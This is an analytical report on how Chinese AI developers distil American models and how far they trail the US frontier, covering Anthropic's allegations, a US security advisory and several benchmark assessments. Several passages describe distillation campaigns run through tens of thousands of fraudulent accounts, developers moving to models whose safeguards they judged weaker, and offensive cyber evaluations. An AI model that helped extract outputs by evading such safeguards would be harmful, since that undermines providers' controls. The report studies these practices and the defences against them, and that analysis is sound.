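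The know-how in an AI research model is harder to carry away than a human expert's. An engineer who leaves Anthropic for Tencent takes years of experience but loses access to the internal model that did much of the research. Engineers may also understand a method less well if an AI system developed it, and so have less to pass on. Hiring engineers from US companies is therefore less useful to Chinese developers than it was when people did all the research.

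But the skill is also concentrated in one file, the model's weights. Someone who stole them could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher at once, whereas a thief could not copy the experience of several hundred engineers. This makes protecting the weights of internal models more important than protecting any single training method.

The thief would still need chips to run the model's experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a Chinese laboratory with as much research labour as an American one but a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35 per cent of the American speed. If it stole a model that quadrupled its research labour, it would reach about 76 per cent of the American laboratory's speed before either had the model. The American laboratory, using the same model with its own chips, would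 more than double its speed. The formula is only a rough guide, and Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

### What a developer can keep, and for how long

The general idea behind a successful method is the hardest part to keep secret, because competitors can get a clue from the product. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1 and explained how it had trained the model. OpenAI's lead was longer than four months, because it had the method before it released o1, but after the launch everyone could see that training a model to reason was worth trying.

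Detailed recipes can stay secret longer. The practical details of RLHF took about 16 months to become public after the InstructGPT paper, but ByteDance and Tsinghua needed only two months to make up for what DeepSeek had left out, probably because many more skilled teams were working on the problem by 2025. A developer today can expect to keep most recipes secret for a few months to a year, and those that only work at large scale for longer, because few competitors can test them.

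The skill of running very large training systems can remain exclusive for years if the team stays together and competitors lack the chips to practise on. Internal research models can also stay exclusive, but only while their weights are secure, and better models soon replace them. An American developer can therefore keep a lead in know-how only by continuing to make discoveries. On the central estimate, a steady six-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 2.4 times the compute. This is useful but much smaller than the ninefold American advantage in chips.

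Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if companies agreed to limit their models but kept looking for better methods, they would accumulate unused discoveries. Someone could leak or steal all of these at once, and a Chinese developer that had not joined the agreement could use them immediately. The companies would therefore need to slow their research into new methods too, or protect the results much better than they do now.

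## How much Chinese models owe to distillation

Through a practice called distillation, a developer can train its model on the answers of an American company's model without knowing how that model was trained. US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

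A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Blocking distillation could restore much of the American lead if the government is right, but on the other view Chinese developers would keep advancing, with more time and money needed.

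### How a model learns from another model's answers

To imitate a teacher model, the student reads a problem and the beginning of the teacher's saved answer, and predicts the next word. Its error, or loss, for the whole answer is

−Σ log *p*(word)

where *p* is the probability that the student gave to each word the teacher actually wrote. A word to which the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30 to the loss. If training raises that probability to 0.8, the word adds only 0.22. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on its contractors' answers in the same way, except that people wrote them.

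An earlier form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, passes on more information. The student model learns the probabilities the teacher model assigns to every possible next word, for example 60 per cent for "because", 30 per cent for "since" and 10 per cent for everything else. The researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this isn't possible with models behind an API, because their owners don't reveal these probabilities. A Chinese developer that distils Claude or GPT sees only the finished text, so it needs more examples to learn the same thing.

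A student model easily picks up its teacher's style. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that some Chinese models say they are Claude because that phrase appeared in the answers they trained on. Worked reasoning is more valuable because it gives the student a way to approach the problem as well as the answer. For tool use, the developer can record the teacher opening a file, running a test, reading the error and trying again, so the student can learn those steps.

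The teacher model can also write practice problems, grade other models' attempts or clean up existing data. Lambert thinks much of what people call distillation is this kind of processing, which any of several models could do.

### What two experiments in Shanghai found

In November 2024 researchers led by a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tested how far distillation could reproduce OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1 (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024, *O1 Replication Journey*). In their main experiment, they trained an Alibaba mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1. The resulting model solved 13 of 30 problems from a demanding American school competition, compared with 12 for o1-preview, an early version of o1.

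A difference of one problem means little, and o1-preview was probably the wrong comparison. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) identifies the teacher as o1-mini, which solved 21 of the same problems, so the student had not overtaken its teacher. On an easier set of 500 problems, the student came closer, scoring 87.2 per cent to o1-mini's 90.

For the other experiment, Huang and colleagues picked about 5,000 of the distilled answers in which the model had reconsidered its own work. They translated these into Chinese, which gave them 10,750 training examples in the two languages, and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. All the examples were about mathematics, but the researchers tested the model on tasks outside mathematics.

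| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of general answers, first set of questions | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Quality of general answers, second set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting false assumptions in a question | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Facts, in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Facts, in Chinese | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| Facts, another Chinese test | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety, average of three tests | 94.3 | 93.0 |

The student model learned to plan and check its answers, which helped even on subjects that the examples didn't cover, but it gained no factual knowledge. It sometimes wrote as if it were using a search engine, which it didn't have, and made up the results. Three experts judged its general answers on only 100 questions, and they may have been swayed partly by the answers' greater length and better organisation.

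The improvement outside mathematics supports Anthropic's warning, based on its own research, that distilling general reasoning can also make a student model more capable in biology or hacking. The safety result is less alarming than Anthropic's claim that safeguards don't carry over. Qwen2.5 already had its own safeguards, and they mostly survived distillation, although the score on one of the three tests fell from 92 to 86.5.

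### Why the student still needs its own training

Distillation can take a student model past its teacher if the developer selects which of the teacher's answers to train on. If a teacher solves a problem only once in four attempts, the developer can discard the wrong answers and train the student on the right one. Huang and colleagues argue that a distilled student can never pass its teacher, which is true of simple copying, but developers rarely copy everything. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which was once Anthropic's best model, ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus.

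However, a developer cannot select a right answer if no teacher gives one. To solve harder problems, the student model has to practise through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) credits this stage with the real leaps in ability. This training uses the student's own attempts, so a developer cannot replace them with answers from Claude. Lambert adds that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

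Distillation helps the practice get started. With GRPO, the method described earlier, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight has a 0.8 per cent chance of containing a right answer. If examples from a teacher raise its success rate to 5 per cent, the chance rises to 34 per cent, which can save a great deal of compute.

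But developers can train a model without distilling from another one. Beren describes a slower method in which the model makes many attempts, keeps the best and trains on those. DeepSeek's R1 experiment worked without demonstrations. Chinese companies could also hire experts to write worked solutions, as American companies do through suppliers such as Scale AI. Beren thinks Chinese developers prefer distillation mainly because it is much cheaper.

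Beren thinks the hardest part of reinforcement learning is building varied practice tasks that a model can't pass by cheating, and he expects a developer to do that itself. But according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Claude to help build such tasks, and Z.ai had it write tasks and judge other models' answers. Losing access to American models could therefore hurt Chinese developers more than Beren expects, because they would lose help with this work as well as outputs to train on.

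Chinese developers' published training recipes show how much work remains after distillation. According to Interconnects, Z.ai trained GLM-5 on example answers and then ran three rounds of reinforcement learning, one each for reasoning, tool use and general use. A dataset of Claude's answers could have helped with the examples, but Z.ai had to build and run the reinforcement learning itself.

### What Anthropic alleges

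Most of the public figures on distillation come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The two add up to the widely quoted total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts.

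Anthropic's September report contained much higher numbers.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February or June 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
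| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The September figures add up to about 190 million. Adding the earlier ones would count some of Alibaba's exchanges twice, because the periods overlap.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions. It based them on internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, nearly half of MiniMax's requests moved to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

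Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts, and the company used the February findings to argue for export controls. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the allegations in June. It did not immediately respond in September either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Even if the counts are accurate, an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai over ten days in June were used to clean up data Z.ai had already collected. Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. One of those customers, whom Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, unknowingly sent surveillance data to Anthropic as a result. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for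 training, but Anthropic does not say how many.

From the February figures, Lambert roughly estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. A similar dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he helped to build, had 20 billion. He thought the larger amount could meaningfully improve Moonshot's and MiniMax's models, but considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

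The September figures weaken that view of DeepSeek, since 12.1 million exchanges is about 80 times the earlier count. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. That is far more than Alibaba would need for a set of example answers, which Lambert puts at roughly a million prompts. One coding task can take dozens of exchanges, which may explain part of the gap. Alibaba also used Claude for research and engineering, so the total includes that work as well as distillation.

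### The American security agencies' advisory

The September joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI makes a stronger claim than Anthropic does. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including StepFun, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. But the scale shows only that the companies found the answers useful. To show that distillation was the core, the agencies would need to compare it with the companies' other work.

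Some of the dates in the account given by the NSA, CISA and FBI also conflict. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before most of the 12 came out. Three of them came out after the stated distillation period had ended: GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

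DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing new versions of V3 until December, so the agencies may have meant these later versions. Sonnet 4.5 could then have contributed to a late version of V3, but not to the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The list also omits o1, although OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking o1's hidden reasoning. DeepSeek may well have distilled o1 or GPT-4o for R1, but the agencies' list is poor evidence that it did.

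The agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 has a similar problem. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic had to restrict Fable 5 on 12 June, two days after its letter to the senators. Moonshot announced K3 in July, and Lambert thinks this left too little time for Fable 5 to have had any effect. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently Z.ai's, and describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed mostly at Opus. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or hasn't published.

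The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so training on its outputs requires no deception. The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

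### Evidence about cause

Reuters searched for evidence of distillation in more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, with companies building software to automate it and hiring people to prepare the data. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

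A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because one expensive question to an American model can be useful many times. That fits the examples in the documents, most of which concern small models that are cheap to run. The documents are strong evidence that distillation is common, but they don't show how much it contributed to the largest Chinese models, because a company is unlikely to publish a paper about breaking a competitor's terms of service to build its main product.

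Timing counts against distillation as the main reason Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones. SCSP compares the best models from each country on Epoch AI's index of overall ability. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the large campaigns that Anthropic has counted, and the gap grew in a year when distillation was supposedly becoming more intense. However, Chinese developers may have distilled American models before 2025 without anyone counting it, and SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

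Cybersecurity is the field where a distillation campaign best matches a model's later results. According to Anthropic, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it turned public data on software flaws into hacking puzzles and collected solutions from another American company's best model. By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills. The puzzles would also have been useful for reinforcement learning, so the distilled solutions may explain only part of that result. Still, Lambert expects distillation to help most in cases like this, when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead and it has no training data of its own.

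He thinks that distillation's overall effect is shrinking as developers do more reinforcement learning. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Researchers building open models have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model has sometimes worked better. Lambert and Beren have reason to defend distillation, since Lambert's Olmo 3 and the models from Beren's company, Zyphra, both use it. But they also have experience training models this way, which most people in the debate lack.

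One explanation for distillation is a shortage of good data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued in June 2026 that independent start-ups need distillation more than companies like Alibaba, which can draw on data from their other businesses. Anthropic later accused Alibaba, the company with the most data of its own, of running by far the largest distillation campaign, which makes this argument less convincing. Alibaba may have found Claude cheaper or better than the alternatives.

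### What Z.ai's delay can show

If distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, a developer that loses access to American models should soon fall behind. Z.ai is an early test case. It missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards were partly responsible.

Before the new limits on rented compute, Z.ai still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, according to The Business Times. The safeguards can therefore explain a delay of at most one or two months, and the compute rule accounts for the possible delay into 2027. Such a short delay from the safeguards suggests that distillation saves Z.ai time, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Z.ai's development depends on distillation.

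But the test is incomplete. Z.ai had collected American answers for months before the safeguards improved, and probably still had some access to American models. Its model might also come out on time but be weaker. It is also unclear whether the safeguards caused the whole delay. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4, and training a model that large often takes longer than planned. Z.ai was also moving some of its work to a new data centre with Chinese chips. A single anonymous source who says the safeguards were "partly" to blame can't separate these causes, and someone working on a late project may prefer to blame the US government.

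Moonshot's experience partly supports this account. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Moonshot's work too. The company then switched to new models from Google and Meta, according to a person familiar with it. This report also relies on Reuters' anonymous sources, and Moonshot was losing rented compute at the same time.

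Comparing models' skills may give better evidence than comparing their release dates. American companies protect some abilities more than others. Anthropic, for example, gives Fable particularly strong safeguards in cybersecurity. If the next Chinese models fall behind in the well-protected areas but keep up elsewhere, distillation probably mattered a great deal in the protected areas.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

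American companies defend their models mainly by looking for suspicious patterns of use. One request for a data analysis is normal, but tens of thousands of similar requests from accounts that behave alike suggest someone is collecting training data. Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to an organisation so it can ban them together. It also asks some customers to prove their identity.

Mistakes are hard to avoid because distillers are rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest accounts. It would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, a pattern that would also fit a start-up whose product had just become popular.

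Companies can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, so a distiller gets less of the step-by-step reasoning that matters most. Honest users also see less of how Claude reached a conclusion, which makes mistakes harder for them to find. New API customers have less freedom to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which some developers had legitimate reasons to do.

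The agencies recommend a more aggressive defence, in which companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This could spoil a training dataset without alerting its owner. But wrongly suspected customers wouldn't know to complain, as they would if they were blocked, and an engineer might put the slightly worse code into a product. With a detector like the one in the example, most people who received altered answers would be honest, so a company would need to be much more certain to use this defence than to ask for identification.

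One company's safeguards send distillers to another. Z.ai gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills and moved to an older Claude model and another company's best model because it considered their safeguards weaker. Moonshot similarly moved to Google and Meta. If companies shared warnings, a distiller caught by one would find it harder to start again elsewhere. But the companies would also be giving competitors information about their customers, and a mistaken accusation could shut an honest customer out of every leading model at once.

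A company could offer its best models only in its own products and not through an API. Lambert doubts that any leading company would do this, because too much of its business depends on the API. He supports action against companies that break into APIs, but in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* he objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because he fears it will discredit a technique that universities and small companies need.

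Terms of service already affect American developers more than Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and an American start-up that ignored this could expect a lawsuit. But it can freely learn from Chinese open-weight models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that pre-trained its model Inkling independently but started supervised fine-tuning with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Kimi had learned from Claude, Inkling may have gained some of Claude's abilities that way.

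Chinese developers can also distill each other's open models, which no safeguard on an American API can prevent. As these models improve, distilling them becomes more useful, so blocking access to American outputs will probably delay Chinese developers less a year from now than it does today. A block would still matter for skills that only the best American models have.

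## How far behind Chinese developers are

In 2026, published estimates of the capability gap between the best American and Chinese models ranged from almost nothing to eight months or more. A gap in months normally means the time since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of tests. Chinese models came close to the American ones in office work and led in web design, but were far behind in hard mathematics and hacking. On broad sets of tests, they were usually four to eight months behind.

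### The 2.7 per cent lead

In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led its closest Chinese rival by 2.7 per cent, Lynch reported from Stanford's *AI Index*. The figure compares their scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

Arena scores work like chess ratings. If the higher-rated model leads by *d* points, its expected share of the votes is

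1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With *d* at 39, voters would prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of comparisons.

The 2.7 per cent figure has no direct meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the American model would still win 56 per cent of the votes, but its lead would fall to 1.6 per cent. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would rise to 8.4 per cent.

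Even the 56 per cent figure is weak evidence about difficult work, because both models answer many everyday questions well and voters then choose partly on style. Lynch writes that American and Chinese models have changed places at the top several times since early 2025. Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 on its index of overall ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four.

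### The US government's eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) used nine tests in five fields and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
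| Software | PortBench (unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (unpublished version) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

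To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that

chance of solving the task = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is the same function that turns scores into probabilities in RLHF. CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored about 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 about 800. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. Each score could be off by 28 points, which gives a range of roughly 11 to 18.

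How much this gap matters depends on the task. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, or a 93 per cent chance. On a harder problem that DeepSeek V4 solves 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61 per cent of the time. But where DeepSeek V4 already solves 90 per cent of problems, GPT-5.5 would solve about 99 per cent, only nine points more. This is why the models score almost the same on the three mathematics tests, which are all at high-school level.

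CAISI estimated a gap of eight months by finding the American model whose performance was closest to DeepSeek V4's, which was GPT-5 from August 2025. DeepSeek's own published results suggested that V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The estimates differ by six months because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests. V4 did much worse than GPT-5.5 on the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which were in DeepSeek's report. CAISI gives each field equal weight, so those three tests made up about half of its evaluation of V4.

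Neither selection is obviously right. Someone who wants a cheap model for school mathematics can ignore the hacking test, while a government worried about cyberattacks would give it more weight than CAISI did. Chinese models were weak in the same areas before DeepSeek V4, though. Kimi K2 Thinking slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test when CAISI tested it in late 2025, but it solved only 40 per cent of the problems in a hacking test, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5.

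### Why some of the tests are private

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the data developers collect from the internet, and a model may then repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on similar problems, without making it much better at anything else. CAISI therefore keeps PortBench private. In this test, a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language.

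Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 41.7 per cent on PortBench, well below even the older Opus 4.6.

Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes or see whether its tasks happen to suit American models. CAISI also belongs to the department that runs US export controls, so critics can fairly ask for evidence beyond its own claims. As precautions, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, ran the Chinese models on its own servers, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test to make sure it had set the model up properly. Choosing the tests in advance stops CAISI from dropping inconvenient results, but it doesn't show that those were the right tests.

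A poor score on a private test doesn't prove that a developer trained on the public ones. PortBench may require skills that the public software test does not. A better check would be to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones and see whether Chinese models' scores fall further than American models' do. Chinese models can also do well on private tests. *Kimi K3* (2026), by the research firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Moonshot's model came second to Claude Fable 5 on an unpublished set of office tasks, with 1,543 points to Fable's 1,574.

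CAISI's scores also depend on how many tokens a model may use on each task. Every model gets the same budget, but DeepSeek's tokens cost far less. On a simulated network attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. For $85, a user could run about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4. The extra attempts would help on tasks that the model sometimes solves and whose answers are easy to check, but not on tasks it never solves.

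By July, CAISI's overall estimate of the gap had fallen to about six months, because GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was comparable to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The gap may not have really narrowed, since CAISI's reported results for GLM-5.2 left out abstract reasoning, one of the fields in which DeepSeek V4 had done badly.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in the report "China has caught up in frontier AI" that a gap most people had put at six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

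Kimi K3's results were good evidence for this view. The model came first in Arena's contest for building web pages, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, as The Decoder reported. No Chinese model had won it before. On Artificial Analysis' general index, K3 was comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only seven weeks earlier.

But Moonshot's strongest results were concentrated in a few areas. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 tests for which Moonshot published K3's results. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. However, 24 of the tests measured either vision or the ability to work as an agent, and none covered hacking, biology or advanced mathematics. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, K3 got about 39 per cent right, while some American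 models got close to 90 per cent.

A week after the release, the British and American institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model well behind the best American models in hacking. In one test, each model tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 never did, although it often got part of the way and scored higher overall than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then.

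The other test was a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. Even one success means that an openly available model can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network without help.

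The size of K3's gap in hacking is uncertain, because its overall cyber score rests on the 41 browser flaws alone and so has a wide margin of error. The institutes also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards, which refuse much of this work, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal choosing between available models, K3 may therefore have been much less far behind than the assessment found, or even ahead.

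The assessment shows that Kimi K3 had not caught up in everything, but it doesn't refute Fedasiuk's claim about general use, since few customers need a model to attack a browser.

### One model, five gaps

scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's distance from the American frontier in several ways.

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
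| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the American trend | 2.9 months |
| ECI, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| ECI, compared with the American trend | 6.1 months |
| ECI, time for Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6–11 months |

Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" is close to the five to seven weeks in the first row. Agentic tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong, make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI covers different tests and accounts for their difficulty, so a model gains more from solving problems that few others can. scaling01 initially predicted an ECI score of 158.3 for K3, based on the usual relation between the two indexes. The first test results lowered the estimate to 155.5, compared with 160 for Fable 5.

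According to Epoch AI, the leading ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the 4.5-point gap between K3 and Fable 5 equals about four months. The uncertainty is large because K3's score could plausibly be anywhere from 153.9 to 158.2. K3 would be less than two months behind at the top of that range and more than five months behind at the bottom.

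Because models come out in bursts, comparing a model with its nearest neighbours gives a different answer from comparing it with the trend. Comparing K3 with its neighbours shows where it stood on the day of its release. Comparing it with the trend depends less on the timing of any one release, but understates a sudden leap, if K3 was one.

The first four rows give the age of the American performance that K3 matched. The last row estimates when Chinese models will match the best American model of the day. scaling01 put Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, at about 161. K3 came out a little over three months later and scored 5.5 points lower. At Moonshot's average pace of 13.8 points a year, the company would need almost five more months to close that gap, for a total of about eight. scaling01's fitted trend for Moonshot gives 8.6 months, and the trend for all Chinese models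 gives 11.

A forward-looking gap is more useful to someone planning defences against a new ability, because it estimates how much time is left. But it is a forecast that assumes Chinese developers will keep up their recent pace, which the delays reported in November put in doubt. It also depends on which index is used. If the July trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI.

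### Open-weight models since the spring

Many estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons usually give similar results because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some strong Chinese models are closed.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the closed frontier in the first five months of 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. It also gives the average gap as 8 ECI points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, and at a rate of 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take almost seven months. Converting the gap from points to months can therefore make it seem twice as large.

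A lag measured in months can understate how long Chinese developers will need to catch up, probably because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose American models gained eight points in one jump four months ago, and Chinese models have just reached the level from before the jump. The lag is four months, because American models were last at that level four months ago. But Chinese developers still have eight points to make up, which may take them much longer.

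*Are Open Models Catching Up?* finds the same pattern in three periods, defined by the growth of early chatbots, reasoning models and agents. In each, a closed developer jumped ahead and others worked out how it had done so. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that open models matched the first closed model of each period in half the time it had taken in the period before. Three periods is a small sample. By the time a follower matches the first model of a period, the leaders have usually released better ones.

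In hacking, AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long attacks. AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warned that its result did not show whether the open models could repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

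On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking by October. This suggests that Chinese developers had not closed the gap since July, but it doesn't prove that the gap had grown, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

American developers also released stronger models in the autumn, but these do not affect a backward-looking gap, which grows by a month each month until Chinese developers release a better model. Kimi K3 performed about as well as American models from February and March, so the gap in early December was nine or ten months if no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 overall by then. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November, may have beaten it, which would make the gap smaller.

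### Models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates use models that outsiders could test, and developers finish models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting from that date would lengthen the forward-looking gap by about the same amount.

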